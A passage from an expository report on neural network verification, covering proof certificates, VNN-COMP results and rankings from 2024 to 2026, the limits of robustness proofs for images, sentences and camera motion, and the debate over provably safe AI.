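Ladner and colleagues cite three works on producing such proofs. In 2022, Isac, Barrett and colleagues developed a method based on Farkas' lemma. In 2025, Elboher, Isac and colleagues extended the idea to verifiers that first replace the network with a simpler one. One part of their proof shows that the simpler network has the property, and the other shows that the original network then has it too. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, from the team behind NeuralSAT, have worked on generating and checking proofs.

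Proofs can be very large because every leaf needs its own coefficients. In the β-CROWN experiments on one CIFAR-10 network, the faster version of the search examined an average of about 208,000 cases per property. Even if only half of these were leaves, storing a four-byte coefficient for each of the 3,072 input values at every leaf would take about 1.3 gigabytes per property. A checker can avoid storing these coefficients by computing the worst point of the input box itself, but this takes more computation.

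VNN-COMP does not yet require proofs for unsat answers, though the organisers describe this as a long-term goal. Requiring proofs would have made ACT's 200 answers on the vision transformers easy to assess, but those networks are harder to certify than ReLU networks. Besides adding up linear inequalities, a checker would have to confirm that each linear bound on the softmax function or on a product of two neurons is valid. The exponentials in softmax are generally irrational, so the checker would also need guaranteed bounds on their values.

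## What VNN-COMP results show

α,β-CROWN has won all six editions of VNN-COMP since the organisers began to rank tools in 2021. The table gives the top three in the regular track for the last three editions. Each benchmark is worth up to 100 points.

| Edition | Benchmarks | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 12 | α,β-CROWN, 1,200.0 | PyRAT, 1,000.8 | Marabou, 751.0 |
| 2025 | 16 | α,β-CROWN, 1,566.9 | NeuralSAT, 1,430.2 | PyRAT, 1,228.4 |
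| 2026 | 24 | α,β-CROWN, 2,344.0 | Vibecheck, 2,278.6 | PyRAT, 1,813.6 |

In 2024, α,β-CROWN had the best result or tied for it on every benchmark. Its share of the possible points has since fallen slightly, to 97.7%, while the runner-up's share has risen from 83% to 95%.

The 2024 runner-up is open to dispute. NeuralSAT officially came last with a score of 0 because it wrote its counterexamples in a slightly wrong format, so the scoring program counted them as errors. Brix and colleagues calculate that it would have scored 1,113.1 with the correct format, which would have put it second, ahead of PyRAT. The team had no warning because its answers looked right at submission and the organisers ran the final scoring scripts only later. The organisers planned to run those scripts at submission in future, and considered scoring unreadable answers as zero instead of as errors. In 2026, faulty counterexamples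 still left Agate with a score of 0, despite 254 proofs that counted as correct.

### The 2026 ranking

| Place | Tool | Score | Instances solved | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
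| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 1,028 | 963 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 878 | 898 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 1,026 | 1,022 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 632 | 1,045 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 799 | 759 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 683 | 695 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 204 | 355 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 254 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the 3,373 instances in the regular track, but its success was uneven. On the seven benchmarks that test image classifiers for local robustness, it solved 704 of 903 instances, or 78%. On the other seventeen it solved 2,460 of 2,470, or 99.6%. Almost everything that the best verifier cannot settle is therefore the problem that the field started with, which is whether an image classifier keeps its label when the pixels change a little.

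The extended track had the same top three, with 600.0 points out of 600 for α,β-CROWN, 574.0 for Vibecheck and 478.0 for PyRAT.

### How far simple methods get

SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, solved 1,551 instances, 46% of the track, on a machine without a graphics processor. This result makes the competition look easier than it is, because 823 of those instances come from the sentence benchmark safeNLP. On the other 23 benchmarks, SuperSimple solved 32% of instances, compared with 91% for α,β-CROWN.

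According to Ladner and colleagues, Kaulen wrote SuperSimple partly to measure how far a non-expert can get without a specialised setup. How far they get depends heavily on the problem.

| Benchmark | Instances | Solved by SuperSimple | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware detection | 150 | 149 | 150 |
| CORA team's image classifiers | 180 | 147 | 152 |
| Distribution shifts (slanted digits) | 72 | 61 | 72 |
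| ACAS Xu | 186 | 92 | 186 |
| ReluSplitter | 120 | 52 | 120 |
| LinearizeNN | 60 | 15 | 60 |
| NN4Sys | 194 | 26 | 194 |
| YOLO | 72 | 8 | 66 |

The first two benchmarks now measure little besides whether a tool runs properly. On the CORA team's own benchmark, SuperSimple beat CORA, which solved 140 instances. LinearizeNN is too hard for SuperSimple, but nine tools solved all of it, so it can't rank those nine either. Seven tools solved all 62 instances of Collins RUL, the benchmark on the remaining life of aircraft parts.

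α,β-CROWN solved thirteen of the 24 benchmarks completely, and Vibecheck solved ten of those thirteen completely too. A new method that proves harder properties would gain nothing on them, and neither would a faster one.

### Image classifiers

Each cell below gives proofs first and counterexamples second.

| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
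| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 127 + 33 | 125 + 33 | 104 + 33 | 88 + 31 | 0 + 33 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 139 + 38 | 139 + 39 | 100 + 36 | 75 + 35 | 0 + 35 |
| Certified training | 60 | 27 + 11 | 22 + 11 | 16 + 4 | 6 + 10 | 0 + 11 |
| CORA team's classifiers | 180 | 25 + 127 | 25 + 127 | 24 + 127 | 24 + 126 | 21 + 126 |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 0 + 36 | 0 + 22 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 1 | 0 + 0 |

On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet the tools found almost the same number of counterexamples, and nearly all the difference between them lies in proofs. The best tool left 40 instances open on CIFAR-100 and 22 on TinyImageNet, each with a limit of 100 seconds. (Because the proposers filtered out easy images, these rates are lower than they would be for random ones.)

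The certified-training benchmark separates the tools most clearly. α,β-CROWN proved 4.5 times as many instances as PyRAT on this benchmark, compared with 1.4 times as many on CIFAR-100. Kaulen's selection of 60 instances includes 18 on which α,β-CROWN had already timed out. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 and no other tool solved more than 33, so these totals give no evidence that any current tool can solve those 18.

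More than four in five of the instances that α,β-CROWN solved on the CORA team's classifiers had counterexamples. Some of these classifiers had only ordinary training.

No properties of the traffic-sign networks were proved, but there may have been little or nothing to prove. In 2024, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for all 45 instances of that benchmark, and most of the 2026 properties may be false too. It found only 36 counterexamples in 2026, perhaps because the organisers drew different images or because their stricter check rejected some counterexamples. In a network that rounds to −1 or 1, a tiny numerical difference can flip an internal value, so a counterexample that works in one program may fail in another.

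### ACAS Xu, from days to seconds

ACAS Xu is the oldest benchmark in the collection, and its instances never change. The original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 instances within the limit of 116 seconds per instance. CORA solved 184, and NeuralSAT solved 183.

The first 45 instances in the 2026 results appear to test the property on which Reluplex ran for about 110 hours, with one instance per network. PyRAT proved all 45 in 1.1 to 2.8 seconds each, a little over a minute in total, not counting start-up.

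Much of that speed is recent. In 2024, PyRAT took about 52 seconds after start-up on the slowest of the 45. It ran that year on a machine with 64 virtual processors and no graphics processor. The machine it used in 2026 had a graphics processor, so the hardware accounts for some of the gain.

A fast result on ACAS Xu says little about image classifiers, however, because input splitting works well with five inputs but not with thousands.

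### Progress since 2024

VNN-COMP 2026 included all twelve benchmarks from the 2024 regular track, with the same number of instances in each. α,β-CROWN solved 2,285 out of 2,387 instances (96%) in 2024 and 2,294 (96%) in 2026. PyRAT solved 1,760 (74%) in 2024 and 2,118 (89%) in 2026.

The next table covers some of these benchmarks and four from the 2024 extended track.

| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN, 2024 | α,β-CROWN, 2026 | PyRAT, 2024 | PyRAT, 2026 |
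|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 186 | 186 | 184 | 186 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 149 | 160 | 92 | 119 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 174 | 177 | 79 | 110 |
| NN4Sys | 194 | 194 | 194 | 53 | 163 |
| Vision transformers | 200 | 84 | 123 | 0 | 70 |
| Power grid (ml4acopf) | 69 | 62 | 68 | 32 | 40 |
| YOLO | 72 | 60 | 66 | 43 | 50 |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 45 | 36 | 4 | 1 |

The comparison is only approximate because the organisers can draw new instances each year, and on some benchmarks they clearly did. Collins RUL, for example, had 30 true and 32 false properties in 2024, and 45 true and 17 false in 2026. The time limits for ACAS Xu, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the vision transformers did not change, and α,β-CROWN used the same type of machine in both years.

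α,β-CROWN's result on CIFAR-100 rose from 74.5% to 80%, but results on two random sets of 200 instances can easily differ by that much. Its gain on the vision transformers, from 42% to 61.5%, is too large to be due to chance, and so are PyRAT's gains on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

NNV improved even more. In 2024 it proved no CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet instances, and in 2026 it received credit for 93 and 80 proofs, respectively. In between, its team added the conformal method, so some of the credited proofs may be only statistical guarantees.

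Comparisons between years will remain this rough until some instances stay the same from year to year. In 2024, Brix and colleagues suggested scored benchmarks designed to track progress, and Ladner and colleagues repeated the suggestion in 2026.

### Vibecheck

Vibecheck, which came second in 2026, did not exist at the previous edition. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", a term for software whose developers describe what they want and let an AI system write most of the code.

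The same two people, with Eli Pregerson, also entered nnenum, which Bak published in 2021. It came eleventh and solved 1,378 instances, against Vibecheck's 3,108. It solved fewer partly because it handles mainly ReLU networks and has results on only thirteen benchmarks. But Vibecheck also did better on the CORA team's plain ReLU classifiers, which suit nnenum, solving 152 instances to nnenum's 22.

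Most of Vibecheck's methods come from published research. Wehbe and Bak list bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and slopes tuned as in α-CROWN. They describe only its branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors as "maybe new". Many of the competition's benchmarks have also been public for years, so a developer can improve a tool by comparing each new version with earlier results. Vibecheck is therefore strong evidence that an AI agent can quickly build a competitive verifier from known methods, but weaker evidence that it can invent better ones.

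Vibecheck received no penalties and solved all the logical formulas with known answers. This matters because people may reasonably hesitate to trust proofs from code that an AI system wrote in two months. On ten benchmarks with 1,804 instances in total, Vibecheck and α,β-CROWN both solved every instance, with the same number of proofs and counterexamples on each benchmark. This agreement is a useful check on both tools, although they use similar bounds and could share a mistake.

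### How stable the ranking is

α,β-CROWN finished 65.4 points ahead of Vibecheck. The two tied on thirteen benchmarks, and 38.9 points of the gap come from the traffic signs alone, where α,β-CROWN found 14 more counterexamples. Even so, it would still have won if the organisers had dropped any three benchmarks. To put Vibecheck first, they would have had to drop at least four, such as the traffic signs, certified training, VGG-16 and the vision transformers.

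Without ACT's suspicious result on the vision transformers, the gap would have been slightly larger, with 2,382.5 points for α,β-CROWN and 2,313.3 for Vibecheck.

PyRAT's third place is much less secure. NeuralSAT finished 88.1 points behind it, but without its penalties on safeNLP, NeuralSAT would have gained 89.2 points and passed PyRAT by about one point. NeuralSAT also produced more proofs, 1,639 against PyRAT's 1,586. Whether PyRAT deserves third place depends on how heavily one thinks the scoring should penalize errors.

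A few results contradict each other without any penalty. On an extended benchmark on adaptive cruise control with 50 instances, α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs, and Vibecheck and PyRAT each received credit for 17 counterexamples. Since 34 plus 17 is 51, at least one property counted as both proved and violated, probably because of the tolerance for near misses.

The 2024 results contain a larger contradiction. On the 32 two-level lattice networks, the tool NeVer2 received full marks for 23 proofs and 9 counterexamples, while three other tools each received full marks for 15 proofs and 17 counterexamples. The scoring must therefore have accepted both a proof and a counterexample for at least eight properties. If NeVer2 had received the usual penalty for those eight proofs, it would have lost all its points on the benchmark and fallen from sixth place to seventh, behind CORA.

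### Competing on one's own benchmarks

The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven regular benchmarks, which could give it an advantage, but there is no sign in the scores that these benchmarks decided first place.

| Tool | Average score on the α,β-CROWN team's seven benchmarks | Average score on the other seventeen |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| Vibecheck | 92.3 | 96.0 |
| PyRAT | 54.4 | 84.3 |
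| NeuralSAT | 50.4 | 80.7 |

α,β-CROWN had a perfect score on everything that other people proposed, and Vibecheck narrowly beat it on its own benchmarks. Its lead over PyRAT is a different matter, since almost half of it comes from those seven. On several of them, the team's filtering leaves problems that call for the more advanced methods it has spent years developing.

Other teams that proposed benchmarks gained little from them. CORA came eighth on the benchmark its team supplied, and NeuralSAT tied for third on ReluSplitter, the benchmark its team proposed.

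### Tuning, and using more than one tool

People who download α,β-CROWN, the winning tool, may not match its competition results. Its team publishes the competition version separately and asks people to use the main version for anything except reproducing those results. NNV's developers choose a method for each benchmark, while NeuralSAT's developers use the same settings for all of them, so NeuralSAT's 2,637 solved instances may better indicate how it will perform on a new problem.

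The competition does not measure how much α,β-CROWN's performance depends on its settings, because nobody enters α,β-CROWN with the default settings. Kaulen gives the difficulty of configuring leading verifiers as one reason for writing SuperSimple, and has also published work with Holger Hoos on configuring α,β-CROWN automatically. The organisers have listed less tuning among their ideas for future editions since at least 2024.

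A user can also run several verifiers on the same problem, but the 2026 totals suggest that this would add little to a well-tuned α,β-CROWN. Excluding the doubtful answers from ACT and SobolBox, the totals show only one gain, an extra counterexample that Vibecheck found on TinyImageNet. There may be other gains that the totals don't show. For example, some of Vibecheck's 22 proofs on the certified-training benchmark may not be among α,β-CROWN's 27.

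A lower-ranked tool can be the better choice for a particular problem. In 2024, six of the eight tools failed to prove one ACAS Xu property. α,β-CROWN proved it in about 15 seconds after start-up, while nnenum, which came fourth that year, did so in less than 5 seconds without a graphics processor.

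## What a robustness proof says about a system in use

A proof of local robustness covers one network, one input and one ball around that input. If engineers retrain the network, they have to prove the property again. The CIFAR-10 network with a certified accuracy of 66.04% at ε = 2/255 has 6,604 separate proofs, each covering the ball around one test image, so they don't cover new photographs.

### New inputs

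One remedy is to run the verifier on each new input. Suppose an attacker has changed an image x into x′, changing no pixel's value by more than ε, and the system receives only x′. If the verifier proves that every image within ε of x′ gets the same label, then x gets that label too, because x lies within ε of x′, so the attack did not change the label. The label may still be wrong, because the network can give all these images the same incorrect label. Proofs can also take minutes, which is too long for a moving car.

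The other remedy is to estimate statistically what share of future images would be certified. If the 10,000 test images are random draws from the same source as future images, and nobody used them to choose training settings, that share very probably lies between 65.1% and 67.0%. This is an average, so it doesn't show which images belong to the certified two thirds. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that robustness scores of this kind are averages over the data, not worst-case guarantees. The estimate may no longer hold if the camera or the weather changes.

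### Attackers who ignore the ball

Gilmer and colleagues also object to the ε-ball as a model of attackers. Nearly every defence paper they surveyed assumed that an attacker is given a random image from the data and may change it by at most ε. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep their changes undetectable, and found no compelling example.

Some attackers are not limited to small changes to an existing input. Spammers compose images from scratch, and malware authors can rewrite their code in any way that keeps it working. People who illegally stream a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers put up with visible changes. In the most common example in the literature, an attacker alters a stop sign slightly so that self-driving cars misread it. The attacker could also cover the sign with a bag or knock it down,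 which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Wind knocks signs down too, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs even if its classifier is robust.

The ball also leaves out changes that people barely notice, such as shifting a photograph by one pixel. The shift changes pixels along sharp edges from dark to bright, which usually puts the new image far outside the ball.

Gilmer and colleagues criticise papers that claim to improve security, and accept that there may be other reasons to study small perturbations. Verification does answer one of their complaints, which is that researchers had overturned the reported robustness of 18 defences with stronger attacks. No attack can overturn a correct proof, although the proof doesn't justify the choice of ball.

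### When the label ought to change

Local robustness requires the network to give every image in the ball the same label, which is desirable only if they all have the same correct label. For handwritten digits with brightness between 0 and 1, that condition fails at ε = 0.5, because the ball around every digit contains a uniformly grey image. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that it also fails at smaller radii that researchers use. At ε = 0.4, one can dim an unwanted stroke from 1 to 0.6 and add a new stroke with a brightness of 0.4, which is often enough to make people read a different digit.

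They created some of these images with a program that took images of other digits, rotated and shifted them slightly, and used the closest match as a guide for changing the original within the radius. One of the researchers made others by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and a label counted as changed if at least 70% of them agreed on a new one.

| Radius | Who made the changes | Images with a new label |
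|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | program | 21% |
| 0.3 | researcher | 26% |
| 0.4 | program | 37% |
| 0.4 | researcher | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. On the 100 images edited by the program, the network kept the original label 96% of the time, as expected from the proofs, but agreed with the human labels only 63% of the time. On the 50 edited by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proofs were correct, but they guaranteed that the network's label would stay the same even when an edit had changed the correct label.

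Melis and colleagues certified 93.98% of the MNIST test images at ε = 0.3, but some of those proofs probably cover images that people would call a different digit. The objection is weaker for CIFAR-10, where the usual radii are 2/255 and 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers and changes of 32/255 could turn one class into another.

Finding a distance measure that would solve this problem is as hard as classification. If a measure always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, one could label any new image correctly by finding its nearest labelled example.

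### Learned distribution shifts

Several VNN-COMP benchmarks replace the ball with a set of inputs that matches a real disturbance more closely. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, give the example of a street sign under varying amounts of snow, which no simple formula describes. They train a generative network G on examples of the change. G takes the original image x and a short list of numbers z that control the change. The set to verify is

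all images G(x, z) with ‖z‖ ≤ δ.

The verifier treats the generator and the classifier as one network whose input is z. In the competition version, the change is in the slant of a handwritten digit.

A proof covers every image that the generator can produce from the permitted values of z. Applying it to real slanted digits or real snow assumes that the generator can produce those images. Wu and colleagues rely on earlier theory that a well-trained generator very probably comes close to each real changed image, but a real image can still lie just outside the verified set. They concede that the guarantee is only as good as the generator. When verification fails, they suggest examining the counterexample. If it looks plausible, the classifier is at fault. If not, the generator may need more training data.

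### Camera movement

In MetaRoom, the verifier receives a separate range for the values each pixel can take as the camera moves. These ranges come from a dense three-dimensional scan of a room, so a proof applies to a real camera only if the scan matches the room.

The ranges don't capture how the pixels change together, so most of the combinations they allow never occur. A MetaRoom image has 5,376 values, and as the movement gets larger, the ranges soon include images that the classifier gets wrong. This helps explain why the radii are as small as 0.00001 metres and 0.00025 degrees. Each proof at the 0.00001-metre radius covers 0.00002 metres of travel, so covering one centimetre along a single axis would take 500 proofs. Covering movement in several directions at once would multiply that number.

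In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) keep the connection between the movement and the pixels. For a flat scene, such as a road sign or a runway, a formula called a homography gives the point in the original image that each new pixel shows. They bound each pixel above and below by linear functions of the movement and pass these bounds to the verifier, so the pixels can't vary independently. The method needs no scan, but it assumes a flat scene, a known lens and nothing blocking the view.

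These proofs cover much larger movements, and many networks fail. On an MNIST network from VNN-COMP, the method certified 76% of 100 images when the camera could turn sideways by up to 1 degree, 25% at 5 degrees and none at 10. It certified no images for the competition's traffic-sign networks, though the verifier timed out in 178 cases. Durand and colleagues also tested a classifier that indicates to a pilot whether the runway is visible. They certified 16% of its test images for shifts of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of 1 degree. An approaching aircraft travels 10 centimetres in a few thousandths of a second. The network had no robustness training, which might improve these results.

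### Boxes around sentences

In the safeNLP benchmark, a verifier checks a box of sentence embeddings. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues developed the benchmark's method in *NLP Verification* (2024) and measured how many sentences such boxes contain.

Sentences are isolated points in the embedding space, and most of the vectors between them correspond to no sentence. A verifier can therefore prove a property of infinitely many vectors without covering any new sentence. Casadio and colleagues drew a cube of radius 0.005 around the embedding of each of 989 medical questions, and a verifier proved robustness for 98% of the cubes. They then generated 11,209 variants of the questions, of which the cubes contained ten.

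Boxes that enclose a sentence and several rewordings contain more variants, because they extend in the directions in which rewording moves the vector. One set of such boxes contained 29% of the same variants, but the verifier Marabou could prove robustness for only 62% of the boxes.

Boxes still miss many paraphrases. In later experiments, each box encloses one sentence and up to 16 variants. A new paraphrase lies inside only if each of its 30 coordinates falls between the lowest and highest of those 17 values. If the paraphrase were one more random draw of the same kind, it would pass this test on any one coordinate with probability 16/18, or 89%. If the coordinates varied independently, it would pass on all 30 only about 3% of the time. (Real coverage can be higher, since the coordinates may be related and a paraphrase may fall into a neighbouring sentence's box.)

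For the best classifiers, the verified boxes contained 70.6% of the medical variants and 21.65% of the variants of "are you a robot?" questions. Marabou proved similar shares of the boxes, 73.47% and 21.89%. One would expect this similarity if most of the variants counted were also used to define the boxes, so the figures for variants are weak evidence about wordings that nobody generated.

A box can also contain sentences that don't belong to its class. When Casadio and colleagues asked a language model to reword a question about whether the user was chatting to a human, one answer was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" One annotator judged that only 78% of a sample of such rewordings of robot questions kept their label, and another judged that only 70% did. If a bad rewording helps to define a box, a successful proof guarantees that the classifier mislabels that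 rewording. This looked rare in the experiments, since at most 3 of 3,400 boxes contained a variant of a sentence from the other class.

The proof does not cover the language model that computes the vectors. Casadio and colleagues propose putting the classifier in front of a chatbot to send sensitive questions to a system with fixed rules. A harmless question in the wrong box would cause inconvenience, but the proof would guarantee nothing about a dangerous question outside every box.

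### Evidence for aviation regulators

Collins Aerospace proposed its benchmark on the remaining life of aircraft parts to bring verification researchers and the aerospace industry closer together. Its networks read sensor measurements from a window of time. Ladner and colleagues explain that new machine-learning products in safety-critical aircraft functions need approval from certification authorities, and that developers have to show that the products have no unintended behaviour.

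The benchmark's robustness properties let between 2 and 16 inputs vary by 5% to 40%, and its monotonicity properties shift inputs by 5% to 20%. Both apply to inputs around a single recorded measurement. The benchmark also has "if-then" properties, which require the prediction to lie in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges. Aircraft engineers can use their own knowledge to judge whether such a rule is right. It is much harder to judge a property defined by a ball of radius 2/255 around a photograph.

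In 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace published a report, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)*, on how such proofs could support certification. It used the remaining-life predictor as its example. ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from the same year, sets out a methodology for using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. Durand and colleagues refer to two documents from 2024, EASA's guidance for machine-learning applications and a roadmap by the US Federal Aviation Administration. In line with these, they chose a low-criticality runway classifier, which informs a pilot's decision but does not replace it.

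### The dispute over proofs for advanced AI

Some researchers want proofs to play a much larger role. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and others, argues that developers should have to demonstrate the safety of AI systems above some threshold of risk or capability, because society already holds critical infrastructure to high safety standards and AI systems may soon be at least as safety-critical. The proposed guarantee has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a specification of what counts as safe; and a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification in that model. The co-authors include Christian Szegedy, who helped discover adversarial examples, and Clark Barrett, one of the developers of Reluplex. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had gone further in 2023, arguing that provable safety is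 the only path to controllable general AI.

Critics such as Andrew Dickson replied in 2024 that the world model and the specification are the hard part. A proof is about a mathematical model, and someone has to show by other means that the model matches the world.

Two small benchmarks in VNN-COMP already have all three parts, and they provide evidence for both sides. In cersyve, each network combines a controller with the equations of the system it controls and the system's safety limits. The verifier must prove that a safety certificate is valid at every state in a bounded region, not just at sampled states. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* envisages this kind of guarantee, but the systems in cersyve have only two to six state variables, and the networks have only a few thousand parameters. In the drone benchmark LSNC-ReLU, the world model is a small neural network trained to approximate the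 drone's physics. A proof of stability therefore applies to the drone as modeled by that network and doesn't cover any differences between the model and the real drone.

In a more recent talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes using the most powerful networks to discover algorithms rather than deploying them. AI would then write the algorithms as ordinary code, together with a proof that the code meets a specification. Finding such a proof is hard, but Tegmark says a 300-line program can check it. In tests by his group and others, AI proved existing code correct 96% of the time, up from 68% a year earlier. When it had to write both the code and the proof, it succeeded 82% of the time in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean.

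This plan avoids the main obstacle of the past decade because nobody would have to bound the outputs of a huge network. It relies on Tegmark's conjecture that more intelligent networks can express a larger share of what they know as code. Dickson's objection still applies, because a person writes the specification and the success rates measure only how often the AI satisfied the specification it received. Engineers may be able to write a specification for steering a rocket to a space station, Tegmark's example, but nobody has written one for recognising a runway in a photograph.
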